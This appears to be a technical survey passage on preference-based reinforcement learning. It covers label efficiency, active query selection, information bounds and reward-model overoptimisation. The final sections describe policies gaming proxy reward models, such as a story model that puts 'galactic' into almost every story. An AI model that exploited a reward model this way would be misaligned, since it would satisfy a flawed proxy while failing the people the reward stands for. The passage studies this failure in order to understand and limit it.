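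The short-sighted teacher multiplies the reward for the last step by 1, the reward for the step before it by 0.9, the one before that by 0.81, and so on. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps get about 65% of the total weight and the first step almost none. A clip that begins with a fall and ends with a steady stride would therefore get a high score from this teacher.

Lee and colleagues ran PEBBLE and the on-policy method on two locomotion and two robot-arm tasks, ten times per setting, and gave both methods an exploration phase. PEBBLE did better in most cases, especially on the robot-arm tasks. Both methods often did poorly with the noisy and mistaken teachers, the two that give wrong labels. Lee and colleagues draw no separate conclusion about the short-sighted teacher.

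Declining to choose did not cause such damage. On the four-legged robot, PEBBLE learned more from the skipping and indifferent teachers than from the perfect one. This is probably because the perfect teacher picks a winner even when two clips are nearly the same, so the reward model is trained on a difference that hardly matters. Giving people a "can't tell" button may therefore work better than requiring them to choose every time.

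The researchers also tried to protect the reward model against wrong labels by training it towards probabilities of 95% and 5% instead of 100% and 0%, but this barely helped. Wrong labels remain a serious problem for methods that reuse each label many times. None of the six teachers answers late or gets tired.

In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues compared three feedback schedules with the same total number of questions: a constant number per session, a declining number that began at twice the constant rate, and a rising number that began at half of it. Neither the declining nor the rising schedule brought a large gain on most tasks. This casts some doubt on the declining schedule that Christiano and colleagues and Ibarz and colleagues used, though Lee and colleagues used a perfect teacher and different tasks. The result doesn't contradict the 2017 finding that asking all the questions at the start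 works badly, because all three schedules kept collecting labels as the agent improved.

### Letting the reward model guess

The replay buffer contains many pairs of clips that nobody has compared. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) adds some of them to the training data, using the reward model's own predictions as labels. It uses a prediction only if the model gives the preferred clip a probability above a threshold, usually 99%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 99% threshold means the clips' predicted rewards must differ by at least 4.6.

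A model learns little from training on its own confident predictions. If it already gives the preferred clip a probability of 99%, the gradient on the reward difference is only 1% of its maximum. SURF therefore combines these predictions with cropping. The model predicts which of two full clips is preferred, then uses that prediction as the label when training on shortened versions, about which it may be less certain. This teaches it that a good clip usually stays good when a few steps are cut off.

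SURF also crops the human-labelled clips. If it takes 45 consecutive steps from each of two 50-step clips, each clip has six possible starting points, which combine in 36 ways, so one human answer yields 36 slightly different training examples. These are far less informative than 36 answers about different behaviours. A crop can also be misleading if it leaves out the steps that decided the person's choice.

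Park and colleagues built SURF on top of PEBBLE and also tested it with a perfect simulated teacher. On the window-opening task, SURF with 400 labels matched SAC trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE with 400 fell far behind. PEBBLE had matched SAC with 2,500 labels in its own paper, so Park and colleagues conclude that it needs about six times as many labels as SURF. That is an upper estimate, because the robot-arm tests in the PEBBLE paper all used at least 2,500 labels, and 1,000 or 1,500 might have been enough.

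SURF matched SAC on four of the six robot-arm tasks. In tests on the two-legged robot, guessing and cropping each helped, and using both helped more. The gain over PEBBLE was largest with 50 or 100 labels. SURF also learned to walk from camera images with 200 labels, about as well as an agent that received the true reward.

The threshold matters because a wrong guess can reinforce itself. If the reward model wrongly scores crawling above walking, it will label pairs that way, and training on those labels will make it more confident in the mistake. Performance dropped when the researchers lowered the threshold to 95%. The teacher in these experiments made no mistakes, so they don't show how SURF copes with human mistakes. Park and colleagues also write that 100 or 1,000 queries take a few minutes of human time, but 1,000 would take much longer.

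### Borrowing labels from earlier tasks

A robot that has learned to open windows and drawers shouldn't need to start from nothing when someone teaches it to open a door. Hejna and Sadigh use data from earlier tasks to give the reward model a better start. Their method relies on meta-learning, which looks for initial weights that are easy to adapt to a new task. If ψ stands for the initial weights and Lᵢ for the reward model's loss on task i, training minimises

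Σ Lᵢ(ψ − α∇Lᵢ(ψ))

The expression in brackets is the model's weights after one small training step on task i. The algorithm measures how well the model does after this step and changes the starting weights to improve that result.

On a new task, the teacher answers questions in sessions, much as in PEBBLE. After each session, the algorithm resets the reward model to its initial weights and adapts it again using all the labels for the new task. A version that continued training the reward model from its current weights did worse. The method also relabels past experience, scoring each batch as the agent draws it.

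With a simulated teacher, the method solved almost all of six new robot-arm tasks using about a twentieth of PEBBLE's largest label budgets. Two tasks took 200 labels each, and the most demanding took 2,500. PEBBLE learned nothing useful with these budgets. On three of the tasks, half as many labels were nearly enough for the new method.

But the 20-fold saving counts only labels for the new task. The reward model had already trained on ten earlier tasks, each with 25 variations and 6,000 labelled pairs per variation, for a total of 1.5 million labels. A program generated these labels from known rewards. A person giving one every 5 seconds would need more than 2,000 hours. The approach makes sense if the earlier data already exist or if the pretrained reward model will serve many new tasks, but not if all that data must be collected to teach a robot one skill. Hejna and Sadigh also expect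 training from scratch to work better when a new task is very different from the earlier ones.

In another test, they taught a simulated cheetah to run at a particular speed, asking for 3, 5 or 10 labels every 5,000 steps. The agent learned the task after about 100 labels at all three rates. Collecting that many would take 167,000 steps at the lowest rate and 50,000 at the highest, so the higher rate saved environment steps but hardly changed the number of labels needed. PEBBLE didn't come close to the same performance with 1,000 labels.

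### Tests with people who know robots

For their main human tests, Hejna and Sadigh used one expert who knew both the method and the tasks. This person trained four agents at once, two with PEBBLE and two with the new method, to spend less time waiting between questions.

| Task | Answers per agent | Answers for all four agents | Time until the last answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a point to a goal | 36 | 144 | 22 minutes |
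| Reach a goal with a two-jointed arm | 48 | 192 | 28 minutes |
| Close a window | 64 | 256 | 45 minutes |
| Close a door | 100 | 400 | 1 hour |

This works out at 9 to 11 seconds per answer, including any waiting, about twice as long as the 2017 contractors took. The expert could skip questions, but skipped questions still counted towards the total.

With 64 human answers, PEBBLE failed completely at closing the window. The new method made the questions easier to answer because its agents soon began to touch the window or door, so the expert could compare a closed window with an open one. PEBBLE's questions often showed two nearly identical arm positions. PEBBLE made some progress on the door task, perhaps because the robot could slam its arm into the door. Each method had only two runs per task, so small differences in these results mean little.

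Four people also taught the two-jointed arm, with 48 answers per agent. The new method beat PEBBLE for all four. Its performance held up when at least 75% of a person's answers agreed with the true reward, and dropped when fewer did. This is encouraging, but the three additional participants all had experience with robot learning.

The researchers also moved policies from simulation to a real robot arm. In the two reaching tests, the arm stopped an average of about 6 centimetres from its goal with the new method and 10 to 13 centimetres away with PEBBLE. Both averages fall outside the 2.5 centimetres within which the researchers count a reach as successful.

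### Correcting overconfident estimates

Relabelling makes the stored rewards consistent with the newest reward model, but that model can still be wrong, and the critic adds its own errors. An off-policy learner usually bases the value of the next state on the action with the highest estimated value there, even if it has never tried that action. Suppose it has tried two actions worth 1 and 2, and the critic wrongly estimates that an untried one is worth 5. The learner will use the 5, and the error will spread to the states that lead there.

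*Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced SEER, a method that deals with both kinds of error. SEER trains a second, more cautious critic. In tasks with a limited set of actions, this critic counts only actions the agent has tried in a given state, so in the example it uses 2 instead of 5. SEER then penalises the policy for moving too far from the actions this critic rates highly. When actions are continuous, such as the force on a robot's joint, SEER approximates this with a separate network.

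Bai and colleagues prove that, in a task with finitely many states and actions, the cautious estimates end up no higher than the ordinary ones, and that the two are equal once the agent has tried every action in every state. The proof takes the reward model's scores as given, so the result does not protect against a reward model that overrates something the agent has already done.

SEER softens the labels to keep the reward model from becoming overconfident. If a person prefers clip A, ordinary training pushes the predicted probability of that preference towards 100%, which would require an infinite difference in reward under the Bradley–Terry formula. With a target of 95%, the best difference is 2.9, and training does not push it any higher. The same adjustment barely helped in B-Pref, which used it to handle a teacher who made mistakes. SEER uses it to stop the model from overfitting a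 small set of labels, and combines it with the cautious critic. Bai and colleagues report that SEER did better than both PEBBLE and SURF, with the clearest advantage when labels were few.

STAR, a similar method, also limits how strong the reward model's preferences can become and keeps the policy close to well-supported actions. On the running cheetah, its critic overestimated the true value by 7% on average, compared with 32% for SURF. People also used STAR to teach four behaviours, with 50 queries each: a crouching march for a two-legged robot, a prowl and a high jump for a cheetah, and a backflip for a one-legged robot.

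PEBBLE also used 50 queries to teach a backflip, so this number hasn't fallen since 2021. STAR adds evidence that the earlier methods lacked, because it describes its human teachers as non-experts. However, four demonstrations can't show how often non-experts succeed or how much they differ from one another. All four behaviours are also easy to recognise in a short clip. Closing a drawer properly may take much longer to teach, because the robot has to find the handle before a person has anything useful to compare.

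## Choosing which questions to ask, and how many answers are needed

Well-chosen questions can reduce the number of labels a learner needs, but each answer provides a limited amount of information. When a person picks the better of two clips, the learner gets at most one bit, because there are only two possible answers. A choice among four options, like the one Ziegler and colleagues used, provides up to two bits.

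Suppose the learner has 1,024 equally likely candidate reward functions, one of which is the person's. The ideal first question splits the candidates in half, with 512 predicting each answer. If every answer is correct and each later question also halves the remaining candidates, the first answer leaves 512, the second leaves 256, and the tenth leaves only one. No method that uses questions with two possible answers can identify the person's reward function in fewer than ten questions on average.

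Mistakes raise the number of answers needed. If the person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, each answer carries at most 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, where 0.47 is the entropy of the mistakes, −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 (Peng and colleagues' formula with base-2 logarithms). If the mistakes are independent, the learner then needs at least 10 / 0.53, or about 19, answers on average.

A question also teaches little if the learner can already predict the answer. Suppose 95% of the candidates predict that the person will choose clip A. If the person chooses A, the learner rules out only 5% of the candidates and gains 0.07 bits. It would gain 4.3 bits if the person chose B, but there is only a 5% chance of that. The average gain is 0.29 bits, so the learner would need about 35 such questions to gain ten bits, even from a person who never makes mistakes.

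The 50 answers used to train PEBBLE's backflip carried at most 50 bits of information, enough in theory to single out one of 10¹⁵ reward functions. A neural network can represent far more functions than that, so the learner also has to rely on assumptions, for example that similar movements should get similar rewards. But it doesn't need to find the exact function, because many reward functions lead to the same behaviour.

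### Three ways to score a question

To judge how much a question would teach it, a learner needs several plausible reward models. It can train an ensemble, as Christiano and colleagues did, or estimate a probability distribution over one model's weights and draw many models from it. Each model predicts how likely the person is to choose clip A, and the learner can use these predictions in different ways:

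- **Entropy:** average the predictions and ask about the pair whose average is closest to 50%.
- **Disagreement:** ask about the pair on which the predictions vary the most.
- **Expected information gain:** calculate the entropy of the average prediction, subtract the average entropy of the individual predictions, and ask about the pair with the largest difference.

Here are five possible questions with two models:

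| Model 1 predicts A | Model 2 predicts A | Entropy of the average (bits) | Gap between the models (points) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 5% | 1.00 | 90 | 0.71 |
| 70% | 30% | 1.00 | 40 | 0.12 |
| 99% | 59% | 0.74 | 40 | 0.21 |

Entropy can be high either because the learner is uncertain about the reward or because the person's answers are noisy. If two clips are equally good, two reward models may both correctly predict a 50% chance that the person prefers the first. The entropy is then at its maximum, but the answer is random and teaches the learner nothing. A learner that picks questions by entropy could keep asking about such pairs forever. When one model predicts 95% and the other 5%, the average is also 50%, but a single answer shows which model is probably wrong.

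Disagreement separates these two cases, but it is the same for the last two questions in the table, although the last has almost twice the information gain. If the person chooses B in the last question, the model that predicted 99% is almost certainly wrong, whereas neither answer would be very unlikely under a prediction of 70% or 30%.

All of these scores depend on how well the models represent the learner's uncertainty. If every model in an ensemble makes the same mistake, the models agree and the question gets a low score. This may be one reason choosing questions by disagreement had mixed results in PEBBLE and in the 2017 experiments, where it made learning worse on some tasks.

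### Exploring first and asking later

Mathematicians have tried to prove how many answers a good learner needs. In *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (2022), Kong and Yang showed that an agent can do all its exploring before anyone gives feedback. The agent plays many runs without a reward, looking for situations it knows little about, and stores what happens. It then selects some of the stored actions, and a person marks each one as good or bad. The agent learns a reward function from these labels and uses it to compute a policy from the stored experience, without acting again.

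Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of labels is at most

steps per run × D² / Δ²

D measures how complex the possible reward functions are. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, D grows in proportion to the number of features, so doubling the number of features requires about four times as many labels. The number of steps matters because the algorithm learns a separate reward function for each step of a run.

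Δ describes how reliable the person is. The proof assumes that the person answers each question correctly with a probability above 0.5 + Δ. Δ is about 0.3 for someone who is right 80% of the time and about 0.05 for someone who is right 55% of the time. The less reliable person has to give about 36 times as many labels.

The bound doesn't depend on the size of the environment or on how close to optimal the policy must be. Every action is either good or bad, so with enough labels the algorithm probably classifies all the stored actions correctly, and it needs no more labels after that. A larger environment or a stricter target requires more exploration, which takes environment steps but no human time.

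The guarantee applies only to environments with a manageable number of states or a simple linear structure. It also assumes the algorithm knows in advance which family of functions describes the person's answers. An Atari game played from screen images doesn't meet these conditions.

The algorithm chooses all its questions before it receives any answers, so a team could divide the list and answer it in parallel, and a delay of days would do no harm. It picks each question by looking for an action on which two reward functions could still differ a lot even though they nearly agree on all the actions already selected. Each selection makes similar actions less useful, so the list contains few near-duplicates.

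The 2017 agents with only early labels did poorly, but those labels covered an untrained policy's play. Kong and Yang's agent, in contrast, explores thoroughly before the first question. PEBBLE also has an exploration phase, though a more limited one. Zhan and colleagues (2023) also analysed exploration before any feedback, in a setting where people compare whole runs instead of rating single actions.

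### Comparisons that miss the point

A language model can't try out every response before people start judging, so it has to explore while it collects labels. One way to explore is optimism, where the model favours responses that might be very good. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* shows how optimism can waste labels when people only give comparisons.

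Suppose there are three possible responses, one with a reward of 1 and two with a reward of 0. A learner that knows little about how the two bad responses compare with the good one may think that either could be better than the good one, so it produces both and asks a person to compare them. The answer doesn't show how either compares with the good response, so the learner stays just as uncertain and asks about the same two again.

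The paper proves that one earlier method has at least a 16% chance of getting stuck like this for exp(r/β) / 2 rounds, where r is the highest possible reward and β is the weight of a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If r is 1 and β is 0.1, that is about 11,000 comparisons.

Comparing each new response with one from the starting model doesn't solve the problem. If the starting model is poor, the new response nearly always wins, so the answer provides little information. The paper's method compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. The response it has to beat therefore gets better as training goes on, and the outcome stays uncertain.

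For this method, the paper bounds the regret, which is the total amount by which the policies used during training fall short of the best one. After T rounds, the regret grows roughly in proportion to

T^((β + 1)/(β + 2))

Each round has one comparison, so T is the number of labels. For β = 0.02, about the best value reported for OpenAI's InstructGPT, halving the average shortfall per round takes about four times as many comparisons. But the proof covers only a single prompt with a fixed list of possible responses, and the bound grows at least as fast as the square of the number of responses. For 1,000 responses, that is a factor of at least a million. The result is therefore more useful as advice on what to compare than as an estimate of how many labels a language model needs.

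### When only a few pairs are hard

Most guarantees of this kind describe the worst case. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) derived a bound that depends on how difficult the particular set of questions is. Their learner has a fixed pool of response pairs and must identify the response people prefer in each pair.

Suppose the learner estimates that response A is better by 0.8, with a margin of error of 0.5. The estimate is imprecise, but A is almost certainly better, so the learner doesn't need to ask. For another pair, the estimate is 0.1 with a margin of 0.3, so either response could be better. Zhao and Jun subtract the size of the estimated difference from the margin of error and ask about the pair with the highest result. Here that is the second pair, which gets 0.2, while the first gets −0.3.

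Zhao and Jun's rule can save many labels because it stops collecting labels for easy pairs once they are clear. Suppose there are 100 unrelated pairs, 99 with a true difference of 1 and one with a difference of 0.1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a method that reduces uncertainty evenly needs 100 / 0.1² = 10,000 labels, while Zhao and Jun's rule needs 100 + 1 / 0.1² = 200.

Zhao and Jun also give a more complicated algorithm for the general case. Its bound assumes Bradley–Terry answers, a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, and no exact ties. They prove that no reliable method can do much better than the main term of this bound, as long as none of the choices is extremely one-sided. The version they analyse asks all its main questions again at the end, because the proof only works for labels whose questions didn't depend on earlier answers. In their experiments, they used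 a practical version that keeps the original labels.

The guarantees differ in what they count:

| Guarantee | What people judge | What the bound counts |
|---|---|---|
| Kong and Yang | Single actions | Labels; exploration costs environment steps separately |
| *Towards Efficient Online Exploration* | Two new responses per round | Rounds, each with one label |
| Zhao and Jun | Pairs from a fixed pool | Labels only |

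Zhao and Jun also found a case where active selection did much worse than random choice. They simulated 100 pairs, 40 of which had small differences that all depended on the same unknown quantity. Uncertainty sampling, which always selects the pair with the smallest estimated difference, used most of its questions on those 40 pairs and gathered little information about the others. It settled far fewer pairs than any other method, with budgets of both 10,048 and 20,000 labels. PEBBLE uses nearly the same rule by default.

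### Sixty answers per task

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) tested the rules for choosing questions when the reward model is a neural network. Calculating the expected information gain requires many plausible models, and training each one separately is slow. The paper's method, PreferenceEKF, instead tracks the uncertainty in a single network.

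The network has two layers of 64 units, so it has more than 4,000 weights. A table showing how the uncertainty in each weight relates to the uncertainty in every other weight would have more than 16 million entries. PreferenceEKF first trains the network briefly on a small set of labels and finds the 200 directions in which the weights moved the most. It then adjusts the weights only along those directions, which shrinks the table to 40,000 entries.

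After each answer, the algorithm updates the 200 numbers and the table with an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating quantities from noisy measurements, which here are the answers. A surprising answer changes the estimates more than an expected one, and it changes uncertain estimates the most. The algorithm then draws 100 reward models from the updated distribution and uses them to choose the next question.

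Unlike Deep TAMER or PEBBLE, PreferenceEKF learns from each label only once, because the table records how much the earlier labels have determined. This made it about five times as fast as an ensemble of five models that retrained on all the labels after every answer, so a person spends less time waiting for the next question.

Zhou and Biyik compared PreferenceEKF with four other ways of representing uncertainty on 12 tasks, including walking robots, a robot hand twirling a pen, and mazes. A simulated teacher answered 60 questions per task, making mistakes according to the Bradley–Terry formula. On average, PreferenceEKF predicted new answers at least as well as the other methods. Information gain was the only rule for choosing questions that did at least as well as random choice with all five methods. Entropy and disagreement each did worse than random choice with at least one method.

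But PreferenceEKF also matched or beat the other methods when it asked random questions, so part of its advantage came from how it learns rather than from its choice of questions. Better predictions of people's answers also didn't produce better behaviour. When Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the finished reward models, all the methods led to similar results, about as good as training on the true reward or slightly worse.

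### Questions that matter for the policy

A learner can waste questions on parts of the reward function that don't affect what it should do. A robot learning to open a door, for example, doesn't need feedback on which of two ways of falling over is worse. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore chooses questions by how much the answers would reveal about the best policy.

OPRIDE works with a fixed set of recorded behaviour. It trains several reward models and then trains a value function on each, which estimates the total future reward. It looks for two recordings whose difference in value is most in dispute. For example:

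| | Value of recording 1 | Value of recording 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value function A | 10 | 4 | +6 |
| Value function B | 6 | 8 | −2 |
| Value function C | 6 | 0 | +6 |

A and B rank the two recordings differently, and their estimates of the difference in value are 8 apart, so a comparison would help decide between them. C's value for each recording differs from A's, but both rate the first recording 6 higher than the second, so the same comparison couldn't tell A and C apart.

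To limit overoptimisation, OPRIDE also uses a smaller discount factor where the value functions disagree most, so that uncertain rewards in the distant future count for less.

Yang and colleagues report strong results on Meta-World's robot-arm tasks with as few as ten queries. Ten answers carry at most ten bits, which is too little to specify a detailed reward function. They can be enough if the recordings already contain good behaviour and the learner mainly has to identify which behaviour the person wants. The number is hard to compare with PEBBLE's 2,500 or more labels because PEBBLE's agents had to discover the behaviour themselves.

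The method also needs more computation between questions, because it updates both the reward models and the value functions after each one. A person would have to wait for these updates or answer several questions per update, and answering several at a time would make the choice of questions less precise.

### Near-ties or clear winners

Selection is harder with language models because a model can write endless responses to the same prompt. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, used a small language model with 70 million parameters. They estimated uncertainty only in the last layer of the reward model, about 512 weights, from how sharply the training loss rises when those weights change. For each prompt, their algorithm picked a response that was probably good and compared it with another strong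 response, with the response that made the comparison's outcome most uncertain, or with one chosen to balance strength and uncertainty.

With 1,400 labels, the best version of the reward model predicted 59.7% of new choices correctly, compared with 56.1% for the standard method of comparing random responses and 50% for guessing. With 3,500 labels, the figures for the best version and the standard method were 63.5% and 54.9%.

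All five versions beat the standard method in both tests, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. The first test averaged three runs, and the second was a single run in which the standard method did worse with 3,500 labels than with 1,400. Cercola and colleagues picked the best version by its test score, which makes the gap look larger. The labels came from another reward model instead of human raters, and they didn't test whether the language model's responses improved.

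Zhao and Jun tested their rule on Anthropic's collection of real human choices between chatbot responses. Reward models trained on the comparisons it selected predicted those choices more accurately than models trained using five other methods, including random selection. With uncertainty sampling, accuracy rose more slowly at first but nearly caught up. Zhao and Jun's rule also did best when the reward models were used to pick the best of eight responses, but some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

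*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) found that a learner can also do better by avoiding comparisons between responses of similar quality. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote responses, an ensemble predicted their quality, and a selection rule picked two for a language-model judge to compare. The researchers used the resulting labels to train a reward model and, separately, to fine-tune a language model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones without using a reward model.

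The table shows how much the scores improved over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers treat differences below 0.008 for the language model and 0.02 for the reward model as noise.

| How the rule picks two responses | Language model (DPO) | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain outcome (InfoMax) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two responses likely to be the best (DTS) | +0.023 | +0.224 |
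| One likely to be good, one likely to be bad (DRTS) | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest gap that seems possible (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| A large model's response and a small model's, without a judge (DeltaQwen) | +0.137 | +0.100 |

For DPO, choosing the most uncertain pair or the two best responses was worse than choosing at random. The two rules that selected pairs with large gaps did far better, and 5,000 to 10,000 labels chosen this way gave better results than 60,000 labels on random pairs. The savings were smaller for the reward model, which needed about 40,000 labels to match training on the full dataset without active selection.

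These results seem to contradict Zhao and Jun's argument that near-ties are the most informative, but Zhao and Jun want to predict the winner of every pair, and the close ones are the last to be settled. DPO also learns from the responses themselves, so a good answer next to a bad one may be a useful example even if its label is predictable. The label can matter little for DPO. DeltaQwen got the highest DPO score without using any judgements, by assuming that the larger model's response was better. But it did much worse than random selection for training a reward model, and it lost much of its advantage with two other fine-tuning methods. Random selection did much better with those methods than with DPO, though it needed large datasets.

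Saving labels this way requires more computing, since 30 models have to respond to every prompt. This makes sense if the judge is an expensive specialist, but less so if a label costs a few cents.

### Questions that are hard for people

A question can be informative in theory but hard for a person to answer. The human expert in Hejna and Sadigh's tests had this problem when comparing two nearly identical arm positions selected by PEBBLE. Choosing questions by information gain should avoid some of these, because the calculation accounts for expected noise. If one reward model predicts 60% and the other 40%, the gain is only 0.03 bits, compared with 0.71 bits for predictions of 95% and 5%. This only works if the noise formula is right. People may find a pair confusing because the clips are too short or the camera angle is bad, but under the Bradley–Terry formula the question would still count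 as easy if one clip is much better.

Difficult questions also take longer to answer. A question that yields 0.7 bits in 5 seconds provides 8.4 bits per minute of human time, while one that yields 0.9 bits in 20 seconds provides 2.7. A method that picks the most informative questions can therefore reduce the number of labels but increase the hours of work. None of the selection rules in these experiments accounts for answering time.

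Choosing questions is harder still when several people answer them. In an additional test with labels from crowd workers, none of Zhou and Biyik's five methods predicted the answers well. They attribute this to differences in the workers' preferences, since PreferenceEKF is mainly for learning the preferences of one person. If half the raters want short responses and half want detailed ones, a single reward model can only treat their disagreement as noise, and it won't learn what any of them want from more questions of the same kind.

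## How the number of labels limits optimisation of a reward model

A reward model has only a limited number of human labels to learn from, however well the learner chooses its questions. Training can update the policy any number of times, but extra updates can't replace missing labels because they add no information about what people want. They only move the policy towards behaviour that the reward model scores highly, including some that it scores highly by mistake.

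Suppose a reward model ranks 99% of a language model's responses correctly but places the other 1%, which are all bad, above everything else. Someone who checked responses at random would find it very accurate. If the system writes 10 responses and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, the chance that it keeps one from the misranked 1% is 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%. With 100 responses the chance rises to 63%, and with 1,000 it is almost certain to keep one.

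This is overoptimisation, which Ibarz and colleagues saw in Atari agents trained on frozen reward models. To measure it, researchers have to know the true quality of the behaviour throughout training, which would take a huge number of human labels. So *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of the person.

### A "gold" model and its imitators

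The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. It labelled pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as the better response. Gao and colleagues used up to 90,000 of these labels to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy's score and the gold score.

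They did this in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n responses and the proxy picks one, so the language model doesn't change. In reinforcement learning, they used the proxy's scores to train the policy. Here is an example of best-of-n selection with a small proxy, for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Responses to choose from | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
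|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold score jumps around for a single question, but its average over many questions follows a smooth curve that rises and then falls.

### Two curves for gain and distance

To compare runs, Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation had moved the policy from its starting point. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of

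ln(probability of a response under the new policy / its probability under the starting policy)

over the responses that the new policy writes. If the new policy always gives one response, and the starting policy gave it 1% of the time, the KL divergence is ln 100 = 4.6. The distance d is the square root of this, or 2.1. For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing from 1,000 responses gives d = 2.4.

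The average gain in gold score over the starting policy closely fitted these formulas:

- Best-of-n selection: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

α describes how fast the gold score would rise if the proxy stayed equally reliable, and β describes how quickly further optimisation undoes the gain. Both differ between proxies and between the two methods.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gain peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and is back to zero at d = 10. Halving β to 0.05 moves the peak to d = 10 and doubles the peak gain to 5. These numbers only illustrate the formula, since reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion responses per question. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, where d is 3.2.

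The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain there is β times that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.7 with a gain of 1.4. Halving β moves the peak to d = 20 and raises the gain to 5, so the peak can be very sensitive to β. The formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope becomes infinite.

Gao and colleagues link the two parameters to different kinds of error. Random noise in the proxy's scores makes the gold score rise less than the proxy score. If noise accounts for half the variation in the proxy's scores, a rise of 2 in the proxy score brings a rise of only 1 in the gold score. Under simple assumptions, such noise never makes the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall, and so most of β, to responses unlike those in the training data, where the patterns the proxy learned no longer hold. For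 example, longer answers may be better throughout the labelled set, but that pattern may not extend to a twenty-page answer.

### More labels and larger reward models

More labels raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula linking the number of labels to α and β. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance.

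Training longer on the same labels didn't help. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, while one pass over 8,000 comparisons gave a substantially higher one. The reward model had apparently learned most of what it could from the labels in the first pass.

With the number of labels fixed at 90,000, β fell steadily as the proxies grew, so the gold score reached a higher peak, at a greater distance. A larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same distance.

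The minimum of 2,000 labels is probably specific to this experiment. Gao and colleagues mention that other results at OpenAI contradicted their finding that larger models need just as many labels as smaller ones before they start to learn. Later researchers trained useful reward models on 1,000 comparisons, and as few as 50 can be enough to teach a simple robot movement.

### A ceiling that rises slowly

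Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on what any learner can gain from M comparisons. They treat the quality of each possible response as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of m such draws is on average at most σ√(2 ln m) above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the labels contain no information about any others, so the gain can't be much more than

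σ√(2 ln(2M))

The limit is lower if only some of those responses suit the current prompt. The distance from the starting policy sets a separate limit of σd√2, and the lower of the two applies.

The first limit holds however the learner uses the labels, so under these assumptions more computation cannot raise it. The limit rises very slowly with the number of labels. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million roughly doubles the logarithm, which raises the possible gain by only about 40%.

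In the experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and proxy models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from them. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, one based on √M 80%, and a straight line 57%. This is strong evidence that the returns from more labels diminish quickly, but it hardly distinguishes between the two logarithmic curves. The pattern also held when random mistakes changed a third of the labels.

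Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy, and they used labels only on the starting policy's responses. Their proof also assumes that no one chooses new questions based on earlier answers, so collecting labels as the policy changes might do better.

### What a simulated human leaves out

These experiments use a gold model to define what counts as good, so they measure how far a proxy departs from its labeller but not how far the labeller departs from what people want. In the riddle about holes, the gold model scored "pothole" above the usual answer, "sponge". A human labeller makes the same kind of error by preferring a response that only looks better, like the rater who saw the robot's hand in front of the object. Gao and colleagues also point out that reward models may resemble one another in ways they don't resemble people.

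Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, found a similar rise and fall with reward models trained on real human preferences. In separate runs, they trained a 35-billion-parameter language model for counselling and for writing stories. The counselling run used a reward model based on psychologists' judgements. The reward model's score kept rising in both runs. But over 200 training steps, the counselling model's score on an outside benchmark peaked at 3.69 then fell to 3.37, and the story model's fell from 58.9 to 54.8. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

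These benchmarks are also imperfect substitutes for human judges. Three of the paper's authors helped create the counselling benchmark, and a language model scores it. But even without a benchmark, it is clear that something has gone wrong when nearly every story is about a galaxy.

### Staying close to the starting policy

Developers often subtract a penalty from the predicted reward as the policy moves away from its starting point:

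reward − λ ln(new probability of the response / starting probability)

With λ = 0.1, a response that has become 20 times as likely loses 0.3 points. This penalty keeps the policy close to the kinds of responses that people have labelled.

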